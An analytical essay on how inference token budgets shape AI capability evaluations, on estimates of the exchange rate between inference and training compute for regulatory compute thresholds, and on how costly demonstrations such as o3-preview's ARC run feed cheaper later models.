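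*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and used Elo ratings to compare each system's solutions at different budgets. Independent sampling is a useful baseline. The best of 10n independent solutions beats the best of n others ten times in eleven. Those ten-to-one odds correspond to 400 Elo points, so sampling gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, provided something can identify the best solution. Several agents gained more than this at small budgets, because they could learn from earlier steps. With all tasks combined, every agent was still improving at the largest budgets, but by less than 400 points per tenfold increase. At that stage, starting several fresh sessions may be a better use of tokens than extending one.

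How a tester divides a token budget can matter as much as its size. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget. The average score was 42% with one attempt and 61% with ten, counting a question as solved if any attempt got it right. On FrontierMath the difference was 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse with the budget split ten ways.

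### Why a capability test needs a stated budget

If a model succeeds at a task within a given budget of money or tokens, that is good evidence that it can do the task within that budget, but failure doesn't rule out success with a larger one. This matters for laws that require developers to evaluate dangerous capabilities, and for companies that have promised to pause when a model crosses a threshold. A developer who wanted to stay below a threshold could choose a small budget and report a truthful but uninformative score.

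AISI's estimates of models' "time horizons" depend heavily on the token limit. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon on security exercises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the strongest models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest exercise in the set takes a person about 12 hours.

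The apparent speed of progress also depends on the token budget. Over the year before AISI's analysis, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Observers who agreed on every test result could therefore disagree about how fast the frontier was moving if they used different budgets.

AISI now plans to look for a "minimum informative budget", the point after which more tokens no longer let a model complete harder tasks. This is a sensible way to choose a limit where the curve flattens, but it won't always give an answer. A curve can flatten because the model has reached its limit, because the harness loses track of earlier work, or because the test has no harder steps left. Nobody has yet spent enough on repeated attempts at the Erdős problems to say where Astra's curve flattens, and a systematic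 search would cost far more than the original benchmark.

A useful report would therefore state the harness, the number of attempts, the limit on each attempt and how the tester chose among answers. It should also say whether the model was told during the test that an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 points when they didn't.

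### Whether large budgets exaggerate the risk

A reasonable objection is that when a laboratory spends thousands of dollars on a task and checks every answer, its result may greatly overstate what an ordinary user could do. Most people won't run a model for days, build a harness around it or pay for hundreds of failed attempts. McFadyen and colleagues partly accept this. They treat high-budget results as evidence about well-resourced groups and low-budget results as evidence about how easily everyone else could misuse a model.

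The worry is strongest where the cost per success is high. AISI and Irregular recommend dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, which includes the cost of failed attempts that a demonstration may leave out. On the Erdős benchmark, this gives about $10,000 per solution, even though each successful attempt cost less than $250. OpenAI's most expensive o3 runs would also have cost far more than most people could afford.

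Network attacks are a weaker example of this, because using many tokens need not cost much. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The DeepSeek model was less capable, though, and did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5. If a model with Opus's prices completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, each completion would cost less than $300, including the failed runs, so a budget of 100 million tokens is not extreme just because the number is large.

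AISI's simulations may overstate the danger for a different reason. They have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm, so a model that fails can keep trying for as long as it has tokens. In a well-defended network, each failure could alert someone who then shuts the attacker out. Extra tokens would probably help less there, though nobody can say how much less until AISI runs the defended simulations it is now building.

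## How much training compute a larger inference budget replaces

A rule that limits training runs could also cover costly demonstrations if regulators converted the inference compute behind a result into an equivalent amount of training compute. If a larger budget let a model match one that had taken ten times as much compute to train, the rule would treat its training run as ten times larger. The conversion depends on an exchange rate, the number of orders of magnitude of extra inference compute that match one order of magnitude of extra training compute. At an exchange rate of r, multiplying inference by k is worth multiplying training by

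k^(1/r).

A hundredfold increase in inference therefore replaces a hundredfold increase in training at a rate of 1, but only a tenfold increase at a rate of 2. Most published estimates fall between these two rates. The difference between them matters little when someone triples an inference budget, but it matters a great deal when someone multiplies the budget by thousands. The formula also overstates the gain when more inference stops helping, as often happens.

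### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure for such comparisons, the compute-equivalent gain. It applies when a model trained with compute C scores higher with some improvement, such as a tool, a better prompt or a way of choosing among many answers. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is an estimate of the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score. The definition assumes that developers train every model as efficiently as possible. If the starting model was trained badly, C is larger than its score required and the ratio is too small.

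Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on published results rather than new experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with an improvement beat a larger model without it, which usually gives only a lower bound on the gain. On one mathematics benchmark, having a verifier pick the best of 100 solutions helped as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, and used about 200 times the inference compute. On many benchmarks, chain-of-thought prompting helped as much as increasing training compute more than 9-fold, and used 10 times the inference compute. These figures imply exchange rates of at most 1.6 and 1.05 orders of magnitude of inference compute per order of magnitude of training compute. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, but think that together the estimates give a fair idea of the usual benefit.

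Some improvements use no extra inference. Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools improved its results on several benchmarks as much as using more than 20 times the training compute would have, at the same cost per answer. A rule that converted only inference compute into equivalent training compute would not count such gains, or those from the software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 while cutting the cost.

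### Curves of equal capability

A chart with training compute along the bottom and inference compute per task up the side, both on logarithmic scales, can show the trade-off as a curve joining all the combinations that score, say, 70% on some test. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) found that such curves are roughly L-shaped, with a sloping stretch at the corner. Training and inference compute can replace each other only on that stretch, and its slope gives the exchange rate. On the upright part, more inference no longer makes up for less training, and on the flat part, more training no longer reduces the inference needed.

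Converting inference compute into training compute therefore requires both the exchange rate and the range over which one can replace the other. Villalobos and Atkinson ended the range where the rate became worse than 6 to 1, and usually found that it covered one or two orders of magnitude of each kind of compute. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* likewise describes the trade-off as limited, often to a few orders of magnitude.

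Inference for a single task uses far less compute than training, which is easy to miss when both are counted in orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson give GPT-3's training compute as 3 × 10^23 FLOP and the compute for running it once, which produces one token, as 3 × 10^11. Using 100 times more compute on a 1,000-token answer adds about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Making the training run ten times larger adds 2.7 × 10^24, about 90 million times as much. So even at a rate of 2, where it takes 100 times more inference compute to replace a tenfold increase in training compute, anyone who needs fewer than 90 million such answers would use less compute in total by increasing inference instead.

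This is why demonstrations rely on inference, while mass-market products rely on training. In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson expected AI companies to sell cheaper versions of their models and keep more capable, more expensive versions for themselves or a few customers. OpenAI's o3-preview fits that prediction, because the o3 that customers could buy was a different model with a smaller inference budget.

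### Estimates from before 2026

The earliest of these estimates comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks using AlphaZero, in which a network learns by playing against itself. He varied the number of positions each network examined before a move from 1 to 512. On a 9×9 board, 10 times more training made up for about 15 (10^1.18) times less search, down to a minimum of one position per move.

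Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. He thought the trade was nearly even because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. His experiment was unusually clean, because he trained every network himself and could compare them with perfect play. But the game is simple enough for a network to play it almost perfectly after three hours of training on one graphics card.

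Villalobos and Atkinson extended the Hex experiment and found that the rate at which search replaced training changed with the level of play. Among weak networks, it took about 1.6 orders of magnitude of search to replace one order of magnitude of training. Among strong networks, 1.1 orders of magnitude of search replaced 1.6 of training, or about 0.7 per order of magnitude of training. Near perfect play, the trade-off disappeared because the networks needed both.

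For language models, they gave separate estimates for three kinds of task:

- **Most language tasks:** 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of inference replace about 1 of training, unless the task depends on specific facts or a very particular skill, such as rhyming.
- **Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts:** 2 to 3 orders of inference replace about 2 of training.
- **Tasks with answers that are cheap to check:** 5 to 6 orders of inference replace 3 to 4 of training. They had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics.

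The last estimate is the least reliable. It relies on results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote many programs for each problem, and it extends the fitted curve to twice the range of the data. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its programs, it took 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute to replace one order of magnitude of training compute, and generating more programs eventually stopped helping. All of this evidence predates the first reasoning models, which developers train to make good use of long chains of thought, so it is more useful as a record of earlier systems than as a guide to current ones.

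Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, asked a slightly different question: with a fixed total of FLOP, should a developer train a larger model or give a smaller one more inference? They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on competition mathematics problems and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered each problem once. Suppose the larger model has M times as many weights and both models learn from the same amount of text. The smaller model can then multiply its inference by

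M + 3(M − 1)/R

before it uses more compute in total. R is the number of tokens the model will write over its lifetime, divided by the number of tokens in its training data. With M = 14, the smaller model can use about 258 times its normal inference when R is 0.16, but only 16 times when R is 22.

On easy and medium problems, extra inference usually beat the larger model when R was low. On the hardest problems, extra inference made very little difference, and the larger model did better. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not "1-to-1" exchangeable. R is close to zero in a one-off demonstration, so the formula allows almost unlimited inference, and the main constraint is the difficulty of the problems.

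Snell and colleagues' results also suggest that the amount of training compute an inference budget replaces depends on how well the budget is used. By choosing a method to suit each problem's difficulty, they matched best-of-n sampling with about a quarter of the inference compute, not counting the 2,048 samples per problem they used to estimate difficulty. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model with 1 billion weights used search to beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems. A second model, trained to score steps of reasoning, guided the search, so the size of the first model understates the training behind the result.

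Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) want the law to convert inference compute into training compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, they use rates from a 2023 report by Villalobos and Atkinson. They state that 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of inference compute usually replace about 2 of training compute, and that 5 to 6 replace 3 to 4 in mathematics and coding. The 2023 report limited the first estimate to tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts. Pistillo and Villalobos also present charts based on other researchers' data. In one, ten times more samples improved a mathematics score as much as five times more training compute, a rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of training.

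### Newer estimates

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a direct estimate for recent models, using public test results grouped by training compute and number of tokens used. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. He reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of about 25, but these token counts differ by a factor of only about 14, or 1.2 orders. He does not explain the mismatch.

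The estimate is less precise than either figure makes it appear. Each group of models spans half an order of magnitude of training compute, and the training compute of most commercial models is itself estimated. The comparison also uses different models rather than one model at rising budgets, so newer training methods may account for part of the difference. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that his data leave out repeated sampling, which is how OpenAI spent most of o3-preview's budget.

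He also counted tokens, not FLOP, and a larger model uses more FLOP per token. As a rule of thumb, FLOP per token grow with the square root of training compute, so a model trained with ten times the compute uses about three times as many FLOP per token. On that assumption, the smaller models needed 14 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as many FLOP, which would be a rate of about 0.7.

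Both figures can be correct because they use different baselines. The lower one compares the smaller model's inference compute with the larger model's, while the higher one compares it with what the smaller model would use if it wrote as few tokens as the larger one. The 2023 estimates also depend on the baseline. Villalobos and Atkinson describe an AlphaCode example that takes 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute than the larger model, but 3 orders more than the smaller model normally uses. The square-root rule explains only half an order of that gap. For a demonstration that multiplies one model's inference budget, the relevant baseline is that model's own normal use, which makes extra inference look less valuable.

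*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted formulas to 106 small models, none with more than a billion weights, to find the best way to train a model that will produce many samples per question. It found that such a model should be much smaller than usual and trained on far more than the customary 20 tokens per weight. A developer who plans to rely on inference can therefore get more out of it for the same training compute, so an exchange rate measured on ordinary models may understate what a model designed for sampling could do. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) concludes from theory that, for a given error rate, more compute at test time reduces the number of examples that each training prompt needs.

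The rate may be quite different if the extra training is reinforcement learning (RL). Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1 and estimated that 100 times more inference improved a mathematics score as much as 10,000 times more RL compute, a rate of 0.5. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference often seems more efficient than extra RL on tasks a model can already sometimes solve. But it recommends caution about his estimate, because OpenAI removed the values from the horizontal axes, the charts have few data points, and a better RL algorithm can double the slope.

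| Estimate | Setting | Orders of inference per order of training |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex on a 9-by-9 board | 1.18 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Most language tasks | 1 to 2 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Step-by-step reasoning | 1 to 1.5 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Answers that are cheap to check | 1.25 to 2 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Science questions, counted in tokens | 1.4 as reported, 1.2 from his token counts |
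| Ord, as reported by Epoch AI | Mathematics, RL compute only | 0.5 |

The estimates that put the rate between 1 and 2 are not all independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence for that range. Pistillo and Villalobos took theirs from the 2023 report, which used Jones's data for its section on games. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord's essay for Forethought, gives the same range and cites both. Ruiloba Portilla's figure is a separate but rough measurement.

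### Converting o3-preview's budget

In ARC Prize's test of o3-preview, the larger inference budget was about 172 times the smaller one and raised the score by about 12 points. The table converts this increase in budget into an equivalent increase in training compute, at several rates. The last column shows how much training compute a model would need for that equivalent increase to bring it to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

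| Exchange rate | Equivalent increase in training compute | Training compute that would reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 times | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 13 times | 7.6 × 10^23 |
| 1.4 | 40 times | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 1.2 | 73 times | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| 1 | 172 times | 5.8 × 10^22 |

If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and runs it with 172 times its usual inference, the demonstration counts as 13 times as much training compute at a rate of 1 as at a rate of 2. It counts as 4 × 10^24 FLOP at a rate of 2, which is below the threshold, and as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at a rate of 1.4, which is above it. The available measurements can't establish which rate is right, so the developer and the regulator could each cite a reasonable estimate in their favour.

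If a model's training run is already above the threshold, the conversion changes nothing. It would matter more for a promise not to move far beyond the current frontier. Villalobos and Atkinson put the difference between successive GPT generations, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, at roughly two orders of magnitude of training compute. By that measure, o3-preview's larger budget was equivalent to about half a generation at a rate of 2 and slightly more than a whole generation at a rate of 1.

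The choice of baseline matters just as much. The figure of 172 comes from comparing 1,024 samples with six. Compared with a single sample, the budget was 1,024 times larger, which at a rate of 1.4 replaces about a 140-fold increase in training compute, instead of a 40-fold one. Pistillo and Villalobos set the baseline far lower, at about 10^11 FLOP per request for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Such a model uses roughly that much to produce one token, so an ordinary 1,000-token answer would use about 1,000 times the baseline.

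None of these rates comes from ARC puzzles, so they may not apply there. Calculating the compute-equivalent gain requires estimating how much more training would have produced the same score. On ARC-AGI-1, the score rose only from 0% to 5% between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, despite a large increase in training. If pre-training had continued to help so little, no affordable run would have reached 87.5%, and the equivalent training compute would be extremely large. If the comparison is instead with more RL, Ord's rate of 0.5 implies that a 172-fold increase in the inference budget is equivalent to multiplying o3-preview's RL compute by about 30,000. A figure of 40 times is therefore an assumption based on other tests, not a measurement of what OpenAI's extra spending achieved.

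### A 10^24 model that performs like a 10^27 model

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. This implies a rate of 4/3 (about 1.33), well within the published range. At Ruiloba Portilla's reported rate of 1.4, the same increase in inference would make the model perform like one trained with 7 × 10^26 FLOP. At the rate implied by his token counts, the equivalent training compute would be nearly 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

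Ruiloba Portilla nevertheless concludes that his results slightly weaken Ord's argument. They disagree mainly about whether the exchange rate still holds after a 10,000-fold increase. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. If so, a 10^24 model may gain an order of magnitude or two from extra inference and then stop. Ord also expects gains to level off, often after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude, but he thinks companies are finding ways to postpone this. He cites o3, which could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But o3 was a different model with more training, so this is not evidence that o1-mini itself could have used that much.

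Ord's example fits the 2023 estimates only in a narrow set of cases. For reasoning tasks whose answers can't be checked easily, Villalobos and Atkinson expected extra inference to replace about two orders of magnitude of training compute, which would make the model equivalent to one trained with 10^26 FLOP. They thought combining techniques might add something, but only if the techniques worked in different ways. For programming and formal proofs, they expected extra inference to replace three or more orders of magnitude of training compute, but this would require five or six orders of magnitude more inference compute, compared with four in Ord's example.

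### Whether the gains level off

Ruiloba Portilla's evidence for a plateau covers four benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. He averaged the ten highest scores in each band of token use. For models from every half-year period he examined, the averages rose with the number of tokens and then flattened. However, the models that use the most tokens are not necessarily the best, so the curve could flatten or fall even if every model in it would still improve with a larger budget. The top scores on some of these tests are also close to the maximum.

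Tests that increase one model's budget have had more mixed results. Several models were still making progress on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack at 100 million tokens, but a much larger budget hardly changed scores on medical questions. Extra inference also doesn't help when the system can't pick out a correct answer, as with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

An ability can also be out of reach at any realistic inference budget. Epoch AI writes that RL has made models capable of tasks that earlier ones could not have completed with any amount of inference, largely because it taught them to make productive use of longer outputs. The results on PaLM 2's hardest problems also suggest such a limit. In these cases extra inference compute does not replace training compute, and a fixed exchange rate between the two would count an improvement that never happened.

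Roberts and colleagues offer a mathematical version of the plateau. One of their formulas predicts a model's loss, a measure of error, as

E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and k the number of samples. The remaining symbols are constants fitted to the data. As k grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the others stay the same. A model that is too small or has seen too little text can therefore never reach a sufficiently low loss, however many samples it produces. This gives the L-shaped curve its upright part.

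Their other formula has no such limit. It predicts coverage, which approaches 100% as the number of samples grows for any model that succeeds occasionally. The two formulas lead to similar choices about how to train models, but to different predictions about what an extremely large inference budget could achieve. The plateau in the first formula therefore comes partly from how Roberts and colleagues chose to write it. Their experiments used small models on simple tasks, so they can't show which formula would be right for a demonstration that costs thousands of dollars per problem.

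Ord's example could most plausibly happen in formal mathematics and some programming tasks, where a checker can reject wrong answers with very little compute, but probably not in every domain. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores generally peaked at higher token counts over time, although the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. The upper limit in a conversion rule would therefore need regular revision, even if the conversion rate stayed the same.

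### Why one rate can't cover every task

Ruiloba Portilla also compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model made better use of extra tokens on harder benchmarks.

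This suggests that on hard tasks, inference depends on training more than it replaces it. He writes at one point in his conclusion that inference substitutes for training most effectively on harder tasks, but his comparison and Snell and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. If so, a single exchange rate would overstate how much inference helps small models match larger ones on the difficult problems that matter most for the frontier, and perhaps understate it on easier ones.

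If a regulator set a separate conversion rate for each kind of task, with a lower cap where answers are hard to check, a single training run would have a different converted figure for each kind of task people use the model for. The same model with the same inference budget might count as a 10^26 model in formal mathematics and a 10^24 model in medicine.

The word "equivalent" is also misleading when applied to a whole model. Davidson and colleagues point out that more training compute tends to improve performance across many tasks, while other improvements often help with only a few. Even if o3-preview's larger inference budget raised its ARC score as much as 40 times the training compute would have, o3-preview did not necessarily know as much biology, or write as well, as a model with 40 times its training compute. Lawmakers chose training thresholds largely because a bigger run makes a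 model more capable in general, including in ways its developer did not intend, and making a thousand attempts at a coloured-grid puzzle does not have that effect.

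## How a costly demonstration feeds cheaper and stronger systems

A thousand attempts at a puzzle don't change a model's weights, but its developer can train the next model on the best ones. Rivals can learn from a published result which methods are worth copying, and later models often reach the same score for far less money. A demonstration might therefore help produce stronger models months later, and so advance the frontier even in the narrowest sense. Training on a costlier system's output clearly works at least once. It is much harder to show that publicity speeds up rivals, and most of the fall in price would probably have happened without the demonstration.

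### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

Iterated distillation and amplification turns inference compute into a better model. The developer amplifies a model by giving it far more inference than usual, then trains it to give the amplified answers directly (the distillation), and repeats both steps with the improved model. Ord explains the process with AlphaGo Zero:

1. The network began with random weights, so it knew nothing about Go. For any position, it gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win.
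2. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search called the network thousands of times to explore continuations, and so found better moves than the network would have picked alone.
3. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the eventual winner.
4. The improved network guided the search in the next 25,000 games, which made the search stronger too.

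AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in 40 days, which implies about 1,160 rounds. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it was beating AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none. By the end, the network played at about the level of a professional even without search. But distillation captured only part of what the search could do, since the network alone would have won about one game in fifty against AlphaGo Lee.

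The compute for all these games counts as training compute, because DeepMind ran them to set the weights. A demonstration is harder to classify, because a developer can run it as inference for publicity and later decide to train on the output.

However, one demonstration yields little data. OpenAI's largest run of o3-preview solved about 366 puzzles, and Epoch AI's attempts at Erdős problems cost $220,000 and solved five. A useful training set would probably require heavy spending on many thousands of problems, as in AlphaProof's main training on some 80 million formal statements. A demonstration can show that more inference produces better answers, but collecting enough of those answers to train on is a separate, much larger project.

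### Whether the loop works for language models

In October 2025 Ord wrote that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the full loop successfully on language models. He thought the gains might level off quickly, or that the loop might need a larger model at each step or take years of engineering. It might also work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In Go, the rules determine the winner, and self-play can supply as many games as the developer has the computing power to run, but most uses of language lack both a clear test of success and a comparable supply of examples. AlphaProof comes close to the full loop within formal mathematics, since its network learned from proofs that its own search had found and Lean had verified.

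The evidence for a single round is better. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a direct test in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1. The company trained the same Qwen model, with 32 billion weights, in two ways. Reinforcement learning (RL) brought it to 47.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition, while training on solutions from the much larger R1 brought it to 72.6%. Copying the stronger system took less compute than RL and worked better. But the teacher was a larger model, not the same model with more inference compute, so the test doesn't show that a model can keep improving by copying itself.

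Several experiments in 2026 tried that more directly. In *Search-E1* (2026), a model that answers questions with a search engine alternated between RL and distillation from a better-informed copy of itself. A version with 3 billion weights improved from 41.5% to 44.0% over three cycles. The gain from distillation shrank from 0.6 points in the first stage to 0.3 in the last.

*LoOPSD* (2026) amplifies a model by running some of its layers more than once, then trains the ordinary model to match the result. The process continues until it finds no other useful set of layers to repeat or reaches a preset number of rounds. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) has a model revise its own answers and then learn to give the revised version on the first attempt, without any outside labels. In theory, this can make each later revision equivalent to several of the original model's revisions. The paper describes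 this as turning test-time compute into lasting improvement. That is the step that worries people about demonstrations. Without an outside check, a model that revises correct answers into wrong ones would learn those mistakes too.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tested whether such gains build on one another. Its model wrote programs in a small language for transforming text, and an interpreter checked every program exactly, so false positives could not distort the results. Each round of training the model on its own verified programs helped. But in every run, the original model overtook the trained one when both had enough attempts. The training made rare successes common without extending what the model could solve, much as the 2025 comparison of base and RL-trained models found.

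These experiments are small, and AlphaGo Zero needed over a thousand rounds to reach its final strength, so three or four rounds can't rule out continued improvement over a longer run. But they give a reason to doubt that improvement is automatic, even with a perfect checker. Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the loop in public data on commercial models and concluded in August 2026 that the data could not show whether it was operating. He found, however, that the conditions for it were in place. Models were shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that makes best use of a training budget, which makes it cheaper to generate training data with them.

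### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It published the charts of scores against RL and inference compute along with a few complete chains of thought, but did not describe its RL algorithm and hid the raw reasoning from customers. Ten weeks later, on 20 November, DeepSeek put a preview of a comparable reasoning model online. On 20 January 2025, little more than four months after the o1 preview, it released R1 with open weights and a paper explaining the complete training method.

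The timing suggests that o1 influenced DeepSeek. Every rival could see from OpenAI's charts that long chains of thought, trained with RL, kept improving as the compute grew, which is valuable to know before committing chips to the idea. Ten weeks would have been very little time to start from nothing, but in February 2024 DeepSeek had already published a paper on mathematical reasoning with the RL algorithm it later used for R1. The rest of the method was fairly simple. For one version, DeepSeek mostly rewarded a strong base model for correct answers, and long chains of thought developed without human examples.

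Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced a similarly trained reasoning model on the same day as R1. This fits either explanation, because both companies had seen o1 and read the same earlier research. Other ideas in the field have appeared in several places without a demonstration to copy. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that several people independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting within two months of GPT-3's release.

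o1 probably changed DeepSeek's priorities more than its abilities, and may have saved the company some months. There is no public record of DeepSeek's internal decisions in that period, so a more exact split between the two effects would be a guess. R1 following o1 is also weak evidence about record-setting runs, because anyone could pay to use o1-preview, and o3-preview's ARC score appeared only a month before R1, too late to shape most of R1's training.

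ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology in China, has tried to estimate how much Chinese companies gain by following American ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the leading US laboratories have about 16 times more compute, which by itself should give them a 13-month lead, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain somewhat more than that, since they also hear about research, sometimes steal secrets, and buy datasets and RL exercises months later at a large discount. These figures are rough because the 13 months come from past trends in compute and capability, and the distillation estimate relies on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's own R1 experiments.

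Much of this gain depends on being able to use the leader's model. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic traced some 16 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese companies that were collecting its outputs. About 13 million were traced to MiniMax, which concentrated on programming agents. Nobody could collect outputs from o3-preview this way, because OpenAI never sold it. ARC Prize published the prompt and the system's attempts, but Chollet had to speculate about how the system worked. A score from a private model therefore gives rivals a reason to try harder and a hint about where to focus, but it doesn't let them collect the model's outputs.

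Others can copy more from a model once it is public. OpenAI and Anthropic both hide the chain of thought, which makes copying harder, but the code a model writes and the tools it calls remain visible. Sometimes a weaker model can benefit without any training. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games, and that the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Bedi's company sells agent software and the games are public, so this shows how easily a solution can spread rather than how well the cheaper model plays new games.

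### From $4,560 a puzzle to 52 cents

When ARC Prize published o3-preview's score, it predicted that costs would fall quickly and that such systems would soon compete with people, whom it had paid about $5 a puzzle. The table tracks the cost of similar or better scores on ARC-AGI-1. The Gemini 3 figures come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), those for GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and those for Gemini 3.1 Pro from ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

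| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
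| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, according to Skila AI. By then, the cost of beating o3-preview's best score had fallen almost 8,800-fold in 14 months.

The factor of 8,800 reflects the inefficiency of the original run as much as later progress. At its cheaper setting, o3-preview scored 75.7% for $27, and 11 months later Gemini 3 Pro came within a point of that for $0.49, a 55-fold fall in cost, or about 80-fold annualized. The rest of the 8,800 comes from the last 12 points, for which OpenAI had used about 170 times the compute.

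Most of the saving came from drawing fewer samples. ARC's rules allow two attempts, so a model run without a harness needs only about two answers per test grid instead of 1,024. That would account for a factor of roughly 500, leaving a factor of about 17 for cheaper tokens and shorter reasoning. GPT-5.2 Pro cost about 390 times less than o3-preview. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* also attributes this drop largely to fewer samples, not to fundamentally more efficient reasoning, whereas *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* calls the improvement a stark gain in computational efficiency.

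The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a developer can't keep the same score by only drawing fewer samples. When OpenAI drew fewer samples from o3-preview, it scored only 75.7%. GPT-5.2 Pro could reach 90.5% at a lower cost only because it needed less searching to find the right answer, most likely as a result of new training. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* cites Chollet's report on o3 for its explanation, but he wrote that report a year before GPT-5.2 existed.

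With Google's models, it is easier to distinguish the effect of training from that of cheaper running. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost three cents more per puzzle than Gemini 3 Pro had three months earlier, but scored 23 points higher. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Google kept the same prices and that the score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31.1% to 77.1%. Most of the gain must come from changes to the model, because neither a discount nor a much larger inference budget can explain it. Google may have trained the model on answers from Deep Think, its costly setting, which had scored 87.5% in November. That would be a clear case of amplification followed by distillation, but ordinary RL on more problems could have produced the same scores.

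The opposite case is GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model whose price the company cut by 80% on 30 July 2026. According to *BDH-CQ* (2026), Luna had scored 34.2% on its low setting at $0.040 a puzzle. The cut lowered that cost to about $0.008 without any change to the model. OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run it or accepted a lower profit.

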